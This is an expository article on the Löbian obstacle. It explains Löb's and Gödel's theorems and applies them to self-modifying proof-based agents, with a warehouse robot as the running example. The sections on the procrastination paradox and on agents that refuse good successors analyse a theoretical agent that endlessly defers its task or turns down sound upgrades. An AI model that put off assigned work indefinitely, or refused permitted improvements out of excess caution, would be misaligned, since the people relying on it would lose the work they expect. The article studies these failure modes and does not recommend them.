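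The computation required also grows very quickly. If the robot has a camera with a grid of ten by ten pixels, each either black or white, it could see 2¹⁰⁰ possible pictures, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A parent that could simulate the successor's response to a billion pictures every second would need about 40 trillion years to simulate its response to all of them.

The parent could simulate a limited number of cases instead, but this gives a weaker guarantee. *The Self-Improvement Problem* proves that, given a finite list of proposed updates and a fixed time limit for evaluating each one, exhaustive simulation always finds an improvement if the list contains one and never accepts an update that is not an improvement. But "improvement" here means a higher score within the time limit. The paper also constructs a chain of updates in which every update raises this limited score and lowers the true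 one. If the robot tested each new program for only one night, it could likewise approve a series of programs that each did better than the last on the test night but worse over the year.

A proof of (3) from the code has neither problem. It covers every observation without simulating any, and it compares expected utilities as the model defines them, with no cut-off after one night. But it requires the schema (5).

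### The same theory in parent and successor

The derivation so far does not require T and T′ to be the same theory. A stronger theory can prove the soundness schema for a weaker one, so a parent could approve a successor that uses a weaker theory than its own. But the robot wants to replace its route planner while keeping its standard of proof. With this approach, it would have to give up part of its theory, and with it some of its ability to prove things, each time it improved its search.

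The natural choice is therefore T′ = T. The successor would then accept exactly the proofs that the parent accepts, and the parent would need T to prove the soundness schema for T itself. This argument works only if a theory can prove that about its own proofs and still be one that an agent should trust.

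## Why a consistent theory cannot vouch for its own proofs

The robot still needs one premise, a proof in T that whatever T proves to be safe is safe. Löb's 1955 theorem determines when T can supply one. Löb was answering a question from another logician, Leon Henkin, who had asked three years earlier about a sentence constructed to be equivalent to "this sentence has a proof". Does it have one? Löb showed that it does, by an argument that covers far more than Henkin's sentence. In its general form, the theorem is:

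If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

The arrow means "if … then", φ may be any sentence, and T may be any theory that contains enough arithmetic and whose proofs a machine can check, such as Peano arithmetic or ZFC. The sentence □φ → φ is the instance of the soundness schema for φ. It seems a modest thing to prove, since it states only that φ holds if a proof of φ exists.

Suppose a mathematician wants to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. She first tries to show in Peano arithmetic that if Peano arithmetic proves the conjecture, then the conjecture is true. By Löb's theorem, a proof of this step can be turned into a proof of the conjecture itself, so the step is no easier than the whole task.

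### A sentence that refers to itself

Löb's proof uses a sentence that refers to its own provability. The diagonal lemma guarantees that such sentences exist. Let F(x) be any property of numbers that the language of T can express. The lemma states that there is a sentence L for which T proves

L ↔ F(the code number of L),

where the double arrow means "if and only if".

The construction relies on coding formulas as numbers. Let d be the function that takes the code of a formula with a blank, x, writes that code into the blank, and returns the code of the resulting sentence. This is a mechanical operation on symbols, so T can express it. Suppose the formula F(d(x)) has code 5,000 (a real code would be vastly larger). Writing 5,000 into the blank gives the sentence F(d(5,000)), which we call L. By definition, d(5,000) is the code of the sentence obtained by writing 5,000 into formula number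 5,000. That sentence is L, so L holds exactly when its own code has property F.

For Löb's theorem, F(x) is the property "if the sentence with code x has a proof in T, then φ". The lemma then gives a sentence L such that T proves

L ↔ (□L → φ).

There is an old paradox about the sentence "If this sentence is true, then the moon is made of cheese". If the sentence is true, then what it asserts holds and its "if" part is satisfied, so the moon is made of cheese. This conditional is what the sentence asserts, so the sentence is true, and the moon is made of cheese. L has the same form, with "has a proof" in place of "is true". The paradox needs the step from "this sentence is true" to what the sentence asserts. The corresponding step for provability, from "φ has a proof" to φ, does not follow from logic alone. Löb's theorem gets it from the assumption that T proves □φ → φ.

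### Three facts about provability

The proof also uses three facts about □, known as the provability conditions. They hold for every φ and ψ.

- Condition 1: if T proves φ, then T proves □φ. A proof is a finite list of symbols, and checking it is a calculation. T can carry out that calculation on the code of the list and so establish that the proof exists.
- Condition 2: T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Given a proof of φ → ψ and a proof of φ, we can write one after the other and add the line ψ. T contains enough arithmetic to show that this always works.
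- Condition 3: T proves □φ → □□φ. This is condition 1 again, now as a theorem of T. T proves that whenever a proof of φ exists, a proof of that fact exists too.

Condition 1 applies only when T has proved φ. It does not mean that T proves φ → □φ, which says "if φ is true, then it has a proof".

### The proof, line by line

Assume that T proves □φ → φ. Each line below is then a theorem of T.

1. L → (□L → φ). This is one direction of the equivalence that the diagonal lemma gave us.
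2. □(L → (□L → φ)). T has proved line 1, so by condition 1 it proves that line 1 has a proof.
3. □L → □(□L → φ). Condition 2 turns line 2 into a conditional. If L has a proof, then so does □L → φ.
4. □L → (□□L → □φ). Applying condition 2 again splits the right-hand side of line 3. If L has a proof, then a proof of □L would lead to a proof of φ.
5. □L → □□L. This is condition 3 for the sentence L. If L has a proof, then □L has one as well.
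6. □L → □φ. Line 5 supplies what line 4 asked for, so if L has a proof, φ has a proof.
7. □L → φ. Line 6 leads from □L to □φ, and the assumption leads from □φ to φ.
8. L. The other direction of the equivalence is (□L → φ) → L, and line 7 is its left-hand side.
9. □L. T has now proved L, so condition 1 applies.
10. φ. This follows from lines 7 and 9.

Lines 1 to 6 hold for every sentence φ, including false ones. The proof first uses the assumption "if φ has a proof, then φ is true" at line 7. Three more steps then lead to φ, although nobody has given any evidence for φ.

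### Gödel's second incompleteness theorem

Let φ be the sentence 0 = 1. The assumption of Löb's theorem becomes □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. T proves that 0 is not 1, so this conditional is equivalent in T to "0 = 1 has no proof", which means that T is consistent. If T proves this, by Löb's theorem it also proves 0 = 1. So a theory of this kind that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, more than twenty years before Löb's result.

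Gödel's theorem also implies Löb's. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and add the axiom "φ is false" to T. The enlarged theory proves that T does not prove φ, because a proof of φ in T would make φ true, contradicting the new axiom. If T does not prove φ, adding "φ is false" to T cannot produce a contradiction. So the enlarged theory proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Adding the axiom can cause a contradiction only if T already proves φ, so T proves φ.

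Even without Gödel's theorem, a theory's proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the statement of its own consistency, so such a proof would give someone who doubted the theory no reason to trust it.

### What the schema would do to the robot

Return to the warehouse robot, and suppose that parent and successor both use T and that T proves the soundness schema for itself. The corridor is blocked. The successor's fallback action is the slow route, worth 0.60. Another possible action is to ram the shelves at full speed, worth 0. Among the statements that the schema supplies is

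□Safe(blocked, ram) → Safe(blocked, ram).

By Löb's theorem, T proves Safe(blocked, ram), so ramming the shelves is provably at least as good as the slow route. The same argument works for every other observation and action. With two observations and fifty actions, T proves a hundred such statements, however good or bad the actions are. Fallenstein and Soares point out that T would then prove that the new fallback policy is the worst possible policy.

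Restricting the schema to statements about safety, which leaves out 0 = 1, would not help. By Löb's theorem, if T proves just the one conditional about ramming, it also proves the conclusion about ramming. If T can also derive the two values, it proves both that 0 is at least 0.60 and that it is not.

Once T is inconsistent, every target theorem has a valid proof, so the verifier offers no protection. This affects the parent as well as the successor, because the parent's own verifier would now pass anything its suggester proposed.

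A programmer could make this mistake. Fallenstein and Soares note that the diagonal lemma lets us write down a theory that extends ZFC and contains the soundness schema for itself. The extra axioms would look like a formal version of most mathematicians' belief that the theorems of ZFC are true. But they apply to the enlarged theory, including the extra axioms themselves, which makes it inconsistent.

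### A proof in hand and a proof in prospect

The robot can act on a valid proof in T without using the soundness schema. Suppose the suggester hands it a proof that driving through the loading bay is safe. The last line of the proof states that the loading bay is at least as good as the fallback. That line is a theorem of T, so T has already established that the action is safe. It is therefore wrong to describe Löb's theorem, as people sometimes do, as showing that a formal theory doubts its own theorems.

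In that case T also proves the conditional "if T proves that the loading bay is safe, then it is safe", because a conditional is true whenever its second part is. By Löb's theorem, T proves □φ → φ only when it also proves φ. The table shows this for Peano arithmetic, assuming it is consistent. The strengthened finite Ramsey theorem in the last row concerns patterns that must appear when we colour groups of whole numbers. It is provable in set theory but not in Peano arithmetic.

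| Sentence φ | Is φ true? | Does Peano arithmetic prove φ? | Does it prove □φ → φ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0 = 1 | no | no | no |
| The strengthened finite Ramsey theorem | yes | no | no |

When the parent decides whether to install a successor, the successor has not yet chosen its actions, so the parent has no proof that they are safe. It needs the general statement that any action proven safe is safe. That statement covers bad actions as well as good ones, and the difficulty comes from the bad ones.

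T can compare 0 with 0.60 and prove that ramming the shelves is not safe. Suppose T could also prove that ramming is safe if a proof of its safety exists. Then T could prove that no such proof exists. But an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so if there is any sentence a theory cannot prove, the theory is consistent. T would therefore have proved its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem only an inconsistent theory can do.

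So the robot can prove in T, the theory it shares with its successor, that ramming the shelves is a bad idea, but it cannot prove in T that the successor will never find a valid proof of the opposite. If T is consistent, no such proof exists. The robot has no reason to expect one, since a sound theory does not prove that it is unsound.

The difficulty arises only when the parent's reason for calling an action safe is that the successor will have a proof. Suppose the successor's motor controller ignores any command to go faster than walking pace. The parent can read that part of the code and prove that the robot will never go faster, whatever the successor's suggester proposes. This proof is about the controller, so it does not depend on whether the statements the successor proves in T are true. Such guarantees limit what an agent can do, but they do not establish that a clever action is better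 than the fallback.

### The Löbian obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013) and called it the Löbian obstacle, a name still in use. The obstacle is that a proof-based agent cannot justify a successor that reasons in the same theory. Demski and colleagues still describe Löb's theorem as creating serious obstacles for logical agents that must prove their actions meet some standard.

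Suppose the parent and successor both use ZFC, which mathematicians generally assume to be consistent. If ZFC is consistent, it does not prove its own soundness schema, so the parent cannot in general infer that an action is safe from the fact that the successor has proved it safe.

The obstacle arises however small the change is. Even if the successor is the old program with one search routine running slightly faster, it will act on proofs that the parent has not seen, so the parent needs the same schema. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that in this setting the agent "is not able to rewrite itself". More precisely, the parent cannot use this general argument to justify a rewrite, though it might still approve a successor simple enough to simulate.

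So the robot stays on the charger. Staying is worth 0.58, but people who believe that ZFC is sound can see that the new planner would be worth at least 0.59 and perhaps 0.68. The robot therefore loses between 0.01 and 0.10 by refusing it. An agent built on ZFC errs on the side of caution and will turn down good successors, whereas an agent whose theory proves its own soundness can approve any action at all.

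### Would it be enough to demand proofs?

Someone might reply that the parent doesn't need to prove that its successor will be safe. It could require only that the successor act on proofs in T and impose the same requirement on its own successors. The parent can establish this from the successor's code, without the soundness schema. If T is in fact sound, every agent in the line will act safely.

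This can work, and people who are confident in T might reasonably build it. But the parent has proved only that its successors will follow a certain procedure. If T were replaced with Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom that every number is even, the parent could prove just as easily that its successor will act only on proofs in that theory. That theory is inconsistent, so the successor may do anything. The parent's argument is equally good for both theories, so it gives no reason to expect safe actions. That reason comes from the designers' belief that T is sound, which they have built into the agent as a fixed rule.

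A fixed rule also has to specify which cases it applies to. Driving through a corridor must pass the test of expected utility, while installing a program only has to pass the test of procedure. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found the obstacle easy to avoid if there is a sharp boundary between what the agent does to itself and what it does to the world. That boundary is hard to draw when the agent is a robot that is part of the world. The robot might build a second robot or change the software in the warehouse crane, and each is both an external action and a way of creating something that will act later. If the rule treats these as ordinary actions, the robot again needs a proof about outcomes, and the obstacle returns. If the rule treats them as successors, the robot may create them without ever comparing the result with its fallback.

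Yudkowsky and Herreshoff examined a single standard for both kinds of action, but it does not avoid this problem. Under it, an action is acceptable if it is safe or if T proves that it is acceptable, so that approval can pass down a chain of proofs until it reaches an action that really is safe. Write Acc(a) for "action a is acceptable". If T proves Acc(a), then Acc(a) holds, and T can prove this conditional from the definition. Löb's theorem then gives Acc(a) for every action. Ramming the shelves is acceptable because T proves that it is acceptable, as with Henkin's self-referring sentence, and no link in the chain has to be safe.

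### Gödel machines

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, the source of the target theorem, starts with a proof searcher and a problem-solving program, which might be any standard learning algorithm. The searcher generates candidate programs for rewriting the machine's code, along with proofs about them. When it finds a proof that running a candidate now has higher utility than leaving the code alone, the machine runs that candidate. The candidate may overwrite any part of the machine, including the proof searcher.

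The machine's axioms describe what its hardware does at each step, how it earns rewards, what resources its computations use, what its designers know about the environment, and what its initial code contains. Six instructions can alter a proof under construction, and Schmidhuber designed them so that none can insert an invalid line. The machine therefore does not need an elaborate proof verifier.

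If the machine leaves its code alone, its searcher keeps looking and may later find something better. A rewrite therefore passes only if it is worth more than waiting for the alternatives. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, given its axioms, resources and initial search method.

Fallenstein and Soares describe a Gödel machine as a suggester–verifier agent whose fallback is to carry on as another suggester–verifier agent. If it considers changing into a new Gödel machine that uses the same axioms, it faces the obstacle described earlier. It cannot prove that those axioms are consistent, so it cannot rule out that the new machine will act on a valid proof of something false.

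To approve a rewrite, the machine must prove that the rewrite is better than staying as it is, and staying as it is means acting on later proofs from the same axioms. If the axioms were inconsistent, the unchanged machine might find a proof that exploits the contradiction and approve any policy, including, by luck, the best one possible. No rewrite is strictly better than that. The machine cannot rule this out, because doing so would require a proof that the axioms are consistent. So it lacks an upper limit on the value of the old machine as well as a lower limit on the value of the new one. The relaxed version, which accepts ties, would help only if the machine could prove that the rewrite was just as good as that best policy.

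Schmidhuber accepted that, because of Gödel's limits, the machine must ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove. He wrote that this should not worry us, because if a rewrite's usefulness has no proof, "then humans cannot do much either". His argument is reasonable when a proof is missing because nobody knows enough about the environment, but less convincing when it is missing because of Gödel's limits. People who believe that the axioms are sound can use that belief to conclude that a successor is safe, an inference the machine cannot make.

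A Gödel machine may still be able to justify some changes, such as the faster subroutine in Schmidhuber's example, by comparing the two versions directly. A faster proof searcher is harder to justify because it makes the machine act on proofs sooner, which is an improvement only if the rewrites the machine proves useful really are useful.

### Limits on the length of proofs

The box in Löb's theorem refers to proofs of any length, including proofs too long for any computer to store. A real successor would accept only proofs up to some maximum length. According to MIRI, some readers of earlier work on programs that reason about each other's code had a similar worry, that results which relied on infinite methods would not carry over to finite computers.

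The objection is correct for one fixed limit. If □ₙφ means "φ has a proof in T of at most n symbols", then T proves □ₙφ → φ for every φ. If a proof that short exists, T proves φ, and the conditional follows. If none exists, T can prove this by checking every string of up to n symbols, and the conditional follows because □ₙφ is false. Löb's argument fails at line 9 because the proof of L may be longer than n symbols.

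With an alphabet of 50 symbols and a limit of 1,000, the list is impractically long, containing about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ strings. Shorter proofs may exist, and the logician Pavel Pudlák studied in the 1980s how long a theory's proofs of bounded consistency statements have to be. But an agent that expects its descendants to have increasing computing power would want one argument that covers every limit they might use.

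Critch (2016), then at MIRI, proved a version of Löb's theorem for this situation. Let φ(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f(k) be a limit on proof length that grows with k. The growth has to be fast enough compared with the number of digits in k. Suppose T proves that, for every k above some threshold,

if φ(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then φ(k).

Then T proves φ(k) for every k above some threshold, which may be higher than the first. This is because the proof of the self-referring sentence for a particular k is mostly a fixed argument with the number k written into it. As k grows, the limit f(k) eventually becomes large enough for that proof, and the step that failed for a fixed limit works.

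Suppose the warehouse company lets release k of its software use proofs of up to 1,000 × k symbols, and wants one proof that every release can rely on its own results. Let φ(k) be the statement that ramming the shelves is safe in release k. If T proves that every release's proofs of this statement within its length limit are reliable, then T proves that ramming is safe in every release after a certain point. A limit on proof length therefore does not remove the obstacle, at least for an agent that wants to justify the whole series at once.

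Critch was mainly interested in a case where the same effect is useful. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code. A program called FairBot searches for a proof, up to length k, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. When FairBot plays a copy of itself, we can prove from the code that if a short enough proof of cooperation exists, FairBot will find it and cooperate. That is the assumption of Critch's theorem, so both programs cooperate for large enough k. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) contrasts this approach, which uses Löb's theorem, with its own proposal for a logic that avoids the theorem.

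The version Critch published in 2019 as *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* covers formal systems with limited resources, including theorem provers and software for formal verification. In a blog post about the earlier version, *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, he concluded that infinite computing resources did not cause the strange behaviour of such agents. He also suspected that the effect extended beyond formal logic and might appear in neural networks designed for abstract reasoning, but acknowledged that this would be much harder to make precise.

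## How too much trust lets an agent put off a task forever

An agent whose theory contains its own soundness schema can prove that any action is safe. The proof relies on a self-referring sentence, but Fallenstein and Soares think the problem extends beyond formal logic, because a short argument without any formulas leads to a similar failure.

Suppose an agent's only goal is to press a button, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or wait. If it waits, its code stays the same and it faces the same choice at the next step. The agent considers waiting and reasons as follows. At the next step it will either press the button or wait again. It will wait again only if it has found an argument that it will still press the button eventually. Either way it will press the button, so it can safely wait now.

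The agent therefore waits. At the next step nothing has changed, so it reasons the same way and waits again. This happens at every later step, and the agent never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

Each version of the agent correctly predicts that the next one will wait only if it has an argument for waiting, but it mistakenly assumes that the argument will be good. Every version's argument relies on the next version's, so no version ever does the task.

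### The button in the suggester–verifier model

Fallenstein and Soares formalise the example in their 2014 model. There is one possible observation, ô, because the situation is always the same. There are two actions, 1 for pressing the button and 0 for waiting. Pressing has the highest possible utility, and waiting is worth whatever the agent's next action is worth:

EU(ô, 1) = 1

EU(ô, 0) = EU(ô, π(ô)).

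Here π is the policy of the whole suggester–verifier agent. Waiting leaves the code unchanged, so the successor has the same policy and theory T. The fallback action is to press the button.

Before the agent can wait, the suggester has to prove the target theorem EU(ô, 0) ≥ EU(ô, 1), which means that waiting is worth at least 1. It can use the same argument that it would use to justify a new route planner:

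1. Waiting is worth EU(ô, π(ô)), by definition.
2. According to the agent's code, the successor either presses the button or waits, and it waits only if T proves that waiting is worth at least 1.
3. If the successor presses the button, waiting now is worth EU(ô, 1), which is 1.
4. If the successor waits, T proves that waiting is worth at least 1. By the soundness schema, waiting is worth at least 1.
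5. In both cases, waiting is worth at least 1.

Only step 4 uses trust in the successor. The verifier accepts the proof, and the agent waits. The suggester could have proposed pressing the button instead, which is just as good by this measure. But the verifier is supposed to keep the agent safe whatever the suggester proposes, and here it allows a policy that never achieves the goal.

The failure also doesn't show up in the equation for waiting. If the agent's policy is to wait, the equation becomes EU(ô, 0) = EU(ô, 0), which is true whatever the value is. Waiting forever should be worth 0, but we can see this only by considering the whole endless sequence of steps. The equation covers one step at a time and only sets the value at each step equal to the value at the next.

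### A consistent theory can make the same mistake

In this proof, the parent and successor share a theory that contains its own soundness schema, so the theory is inconsistent. But the problem of endless delay is not limited to inconsistent theories. In "The Procrastination Paradox", Yudkowsky used the button story against a proposal that avoids the inconsistency. MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) lists this note among the results of a December 2013 workshop.

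Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed an infinite sequence of theories, T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, in which each theory proves the soundness schema for the next. No theory has to prove its own soundness, so Löb's theorem does not make any of them inconsistent. They are all consistent if ZFC is. An agent that uses T₁ can justify a successor that uses T₂, which can justify one that uses T₃, and so on forever.

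Each of these agents takes an action only if it has proved, in its own theory, that the action leads to the goal, a rule summarised in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (Fallenstein, 2013). Suppose agent n acts at step n and uses theory Tₙ. The goal is for some agent to press a button. Each agent waits if it can prove that a later agent will press it, and otherwise presses it.

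Agent 1 can reason in T₁ about agent 2. If agent 2 presses the button, the goal is achieved. If agent 2 waits, it has a proof in T₂ that some later agent will press the button. T₁ proves the soundness schema for T₂, so agent 1 can conclude that one will. Agent 1 has proved that a later agent will press the button in either case, so it waits. Every later agent can reason the same way about its successor. No agent ever presses the button, so T₁ has proved something false.

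T₁ is therefore unsound, though consistent. In *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, Fallenstein (2013) describes all the theories in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's sequence this way.

T₁ can prove this falsehood without contradicting itself. For any particular agent, T₁ can work through the agent's program and prove that it waits. But a proof has finitely many lines, so checking agents one by one can rule out only finitely many of them, and one of the others might still press the button. To get a contradiction, T₁ would need a single proof that all the agents wait.

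A simpler theory has the same defect. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* gives the example of Peano arithmetic plus an axiom stating that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the axiom is false, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem adding it does not cause a contradiction. Suppose a program checks the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and presses the button when it reaches one that encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in Peano arithmetic. The enlarged theory proves that the program will eventually press the button. An agent that acts on proofs in this theory could therefore hand the task to the program, which would search forever.

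Such a theory is consistent because its axioms are true of a structure that contains more than the ordinary whole numbers. ProofWiki's *Existence of Non-Standard Models of Arithmetic* gives the standard argument, which adds to Peano arithmetic a new number x and the statements that x is not 0, not 1, not 2, and so on. Any finite selection of these statements is true of the ordinary numbers if x is large enough. By the compactness theorem, a basic result in logic, all of them are then true together in some structure. In that structure, x can't be reached from 0 by adding 1 finitely many times. T₁ is true of a structure like this, in which some agent presses the button at a step that no real agent ever reaches.

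Weaver noticed that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's constructions have "a nonstandard flavor" and thought this was probably unavoidable. His own proposal for a line of successors uses an endless countdown of numbers, each one more than the next. These can't all be ordinary whole numbers, because a countdown from an ordinary whole number has to end. But no finite part of the countdown causes a contradiction, since the first thousand numbers, for example, could be 1,000, 999 and so on down to 1.

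A parent can therefore trust its successor consistently without trusting it soundly. Each theory in the sequence can trust the next without contradiction, but some of the theorems it trusts are false. The button argument uses only the soundness schema at each step and the agents' code, so it rules out any such endless sequence of sound theories that the agents could describe. Fallenstein shows that a sound sequence is possible if the agents trust one another only about a restricted class of goals.

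### Why an agent built on ZFC presses the button

If the parent and successor both use ZFC, the suggester cannot carry out step 4 of the earlier proof, the same missing step that keeps the warehouse robot on its charger. It therefore cannot justify waiting, so the agent takes its fallback action and presses the button. This is why Fallenstein and Soares describe the Löbian obstacle as "the way that ZFC solves the procrastination paradox".

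Waiting one step would be harmless for this agent, because the next version would be just as unable to justify waiting and would press the button. "Waiting is safe" is therefore true, but only because ZFC does not prove it. If ZFC did prove it, and the suggester always proposed waiting when it had a proof, every version would wait and the statement would be false. Gödel's 1931 paper uses a sentence that is likewise true because it has no proof. So no sound theory could let this agent prove that waiting is safe, even though people can see that it is.

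The result also depends on the fallback action. If the fallback were to wait, ZFC could easily prove that pressing the button is safe, because no action is worth more than 1. But the agent would press the button only if the suggester proposed it. If the suggester kept returning errors, the agent would wait forever without needing a proof.

### Two demands on a repair

A repair of the Löbian obstacle must let an agent approve sound rewrites, such as the warehouse robot's new route planner, and must also prevent the agent from putting off a task forever. The table shows how the theories considered so far perform, assuming that ZFC is sound and that the suggester proposes waiting whenever it can prove that waiting is safe.

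| Theory that the agents use | Consistent? | Sound? | Can the agent justify the route planner? | Does an agent press the button? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZFC for every agent | yes | yes | no | yes |
| One theory with its own soundness schema | no | no | yes, and any bad program too | no |
| Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's sequence | yes | no | yes | no |

*The Self-Improvement Problem* describes work on the obstacle as a search for ways to reason about successors "without collapsing into inconsistency or conservatism". The last row of the table shows that a repair can avoid both problems and still fail.

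Both demands are hard to meet together because a good rewrite and an endless delay can have the same justification. In each case the agent leaves a decision to a successor because the successor will act only on proofs. The warehouse robot could install a slightly better route planner every night and never deliver a parcel. Each installation might look reasonable by itself, but the parcels arrive only if some version stops installing planners and delivers them.

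Fallenstein and Soares conclude that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back. They had reason to worry, since versions of the button argument had already exposed problems in both the sequence of theories and an attempt to avoid the obstacle by using probabilities in place of proofs.

### Deadlines and discounting

Real agents have limited time, and a deadline prevents the endless delay. Suppose some agent has to press the button by step 10. To wait at step 10, agent 10 would have to prove that the button will still be pressed in time. A short calculation shows that waiting would miss the deadline. A consistent theory that contains arithmetic can carry out this calculation, so it cannot also prove the opposite, and agent 10 presses the button. The agents achieve the goal even if all the earlier ones waited.

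This works even with Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's unsound theories, because the goal now depends on a fixed, finite number of steps. It fails with an inconsistent theory, which can prove at step 10 that waiting is safe.

The deadline also has to be fixed. If each version only has to press the button within ten steps of its own start, the deadline gets later with every new version. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes replacing exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over a bounded period. This avoids the need for a proof about an endless future, but a task could still be put off from one period to the next if each successor started a new period.

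Another possible remedy is discounting, which means giving less weight to later results. Suppose pressing the button loses 10% of its value with each step of delay. Pressing it now is worth 1, and waiting is worth at most 0.9. The agent can prove this upper limit from the definition of expected utility, so in a consistent theory it cannot also prove that waiting is worth at least 1. It therefore presses the button immediately. A risk of breakdown has the same effect. If the machine has a 1% chance of failing for good before the next step, waiting is worth at most 0.99. In the simple button example, then, the paradox arises only if the agent does not discount later results and is certain to survive the delay.

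Discounting can also cause delay. Schwarz's *Rational procrastination* describes Professor Procrastinate, who has to make an important phone call but values present pleasure more than future pleasure. Suppose the call would reduce his pleasure by 10 units, he gives half weight to anything later in the day, and a few hours' delay does 2 units of harm. He counts calling now as a loss of 10 and calling in the afternoon as a loss of 5 + 2 = 7, so he keeps playing a computer game. The figures are the same in the afternoon, so he puts off the call again. Discounting helped with the button because it reduced the benefit of acting later, but here it mainly reduces the unpleasantness of acting later.

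Delay can also increase utility so much that a modest discount does not prevent it. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a reservoir of utility that doubles at every step, while maintaining it subtracts a fixed amount from the agent's total. If the reservoir starts at 10 and maintenance subtracts 1 per step, using it now yields 10, waiting one step yields 20 − 1 = 19, and waiting two steps yields 40 − 2 = 38. An agent with an endless future never uses the reservoir and keeps losing utility to maintenance. A 10% discount is too small to offset the doubling. Waiting one more step and then using the reservoir really is better than using it now, so this delay does not come from misplaced trust in proofs. With a fixed deadline, the agent would use the reservoir at the last step.

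Whether these remedies are acceptable depends on the goal. Some goals already include a deadline or discount, such as delivering a parcel by Friday or making a delivery that loses value each day. If the goal is never to ram the shelves, a later version cannot make up for an earlier failure, so the agent has nothing to put off. But if people want a task done eventually and do not care when, a deadline or discount gives the agent a different goal. With a discount of 10% per step, success after 100 steps is worth only about 0.00003 times as much as immediate success, so the agent would give it up for almost any immediate gain.

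## Repairs that keep formal proof

No consistent theory of the usual kind proves its own soundness schema, so an agent that keeps relying on formal proof has to change something else. It might give its successor a different theory or trust the successor about fewer statements. Most of the repairs below would let the warehouse robot install its new route planner at least once. But the robot also needs to be able to upgrade itself indefinitely, and some version of it has to deliver the parcels.

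### A ladder of theories

In the simplest repair, the parent uses a stronger theory than its successor. Let T₀ be ZFC. T₁ is ZFC plus the soundness schema for T₀, T₂ adds the schema for T₁, and so on. T₇ proves the schema for T₆, so a robot that reasons in T₇ can complete the argument for a planner that reasons in T₆.

No theory on this ladder proves that its own theorems are true, so Löb's theorem causes no trouble. Fallenstein and Soares point out that all the theories are consistent if there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite set so large that ZFC cannot prove it exists. Mathematicians usually make the same assumption to prove that ZFC itself is consistent.

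This argument justifies only a finite number of upgrades. A robot that starts at T₇ and upgrades every night reaches T₀ after a week, and the argument can't justify an eighth upgrade. The levels might run out even sooner, because in the model a robot must justify a successor even when it leaves its code unchanged.

Starting at a higher level only delays the point where the levels run out. We could add a level above all the numbered ones, with a theory T_ω that contains every Tₙ. A robot at that level could choose a successor at any numbered level, such as one million, but the number it chose would be the number of steps left. Adding more infinite levels gives the robot more such choices, but every path down through them is still finite.

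The ladder does prevent endless delay. In the button example, the agents from T₇ down to T₁ can each justify waiting, but the agent at T₀ cannot, so it presses the button on the eighth step if no earlier agent has.

In 2015, Fallenstein and Kumar implemented one step of such a ladder in software for higher-order logic. They used HOL4, a program for writing and checking proofs, to build a model of higher-order logic inside higher-order logic itself. For a given sentence φ, their tool produces a proof of "if φ has a proof, then φ". HOL4's kernel checks this proof like any other, so nobody has to trust the tool. They also had to ensure that φ means the same thing inside the model as outside it, since otherwise the truth of φ in the model would not establish φ. Their method still needs a ladder, because it uses the logic with an added assumption about large sets to justify the logic without it.

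### A ladder of unspecified height

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also considered leaving the height of the ladder open, an approach they called parametric polymorphism. In a simple version of the idea, parent and successor share one theory, P. It consists of Peano arithmetic, an extra symbol κ (the Greek letter kappa) for an unspecified whole number, and an axiom for each statement φ(κ):

if κ > 0 and P proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

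So P trusts its own theorems, but only after lowering κ by one.

Löb's theorem does not make P inconsistent, because this trust depends on κ being greater than 0, which P cannot prove. Every theorem of P is true whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the new axioms are vacuously true, so P's theorems are true. If κ is 1, the new axioms require only that P's theorems be true when κ is 0, which we have just shown. So P's theorems are also true when κ is 1, and the same reasoning applies to every larger number.

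Suppose the robot makes one decision a day and acts only if it can prove in P that the shelves will be safe for κ days, counting today. It can check directly that today's action, installing a new program, will not damage the shelves. From tomorrow, the new program will act only on a proof in P that the shelves will be safe for κ days, counting tomorrow. If κ > 0, the axiom lets the robot conclude that the shelves will be safe for κ − 1 days from tomorrow. Adding today makes κ days, which is what the robot had to prove. If κ = 0, there is nothing to prove.

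The new program uses the same theory and can justify its own successor in the same way, so the rewriting can continue indefinitely. Each proof holds for every value of κ, so an outside observer can conclude that the shelves will always be safe.

The same theory prevents an agent from putting off pressing the button forever. To wait, the agent would have to prove that some agent will press it within κ days. If κ is 0, that means today, so the statement is false when the agent waits, and P does not prove it. Leaving out the time limit does not help, because the agent can then conclude only that if κ > 0, the button will be pressed.

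This repair therefore passes both tests for guarantees about the next κ days, but it works poorly with expected utility. Suppose installing the planner loses 0.10 in deliveries today and gains 0.02 on each later day. The gains make up for the loss after five more days. But the robot has to prove that installing is at least as good as the fallback for every value of κ. Installing is worse over two days, so the robot refuses to do it.

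We could let the robot consider only periods of six days or more. But the axiom lowers κ by one, so the successor's proof would have to cover periods of five days or more, and the next successor's four or more. The minimum again falls with each successor until it can fall no further.

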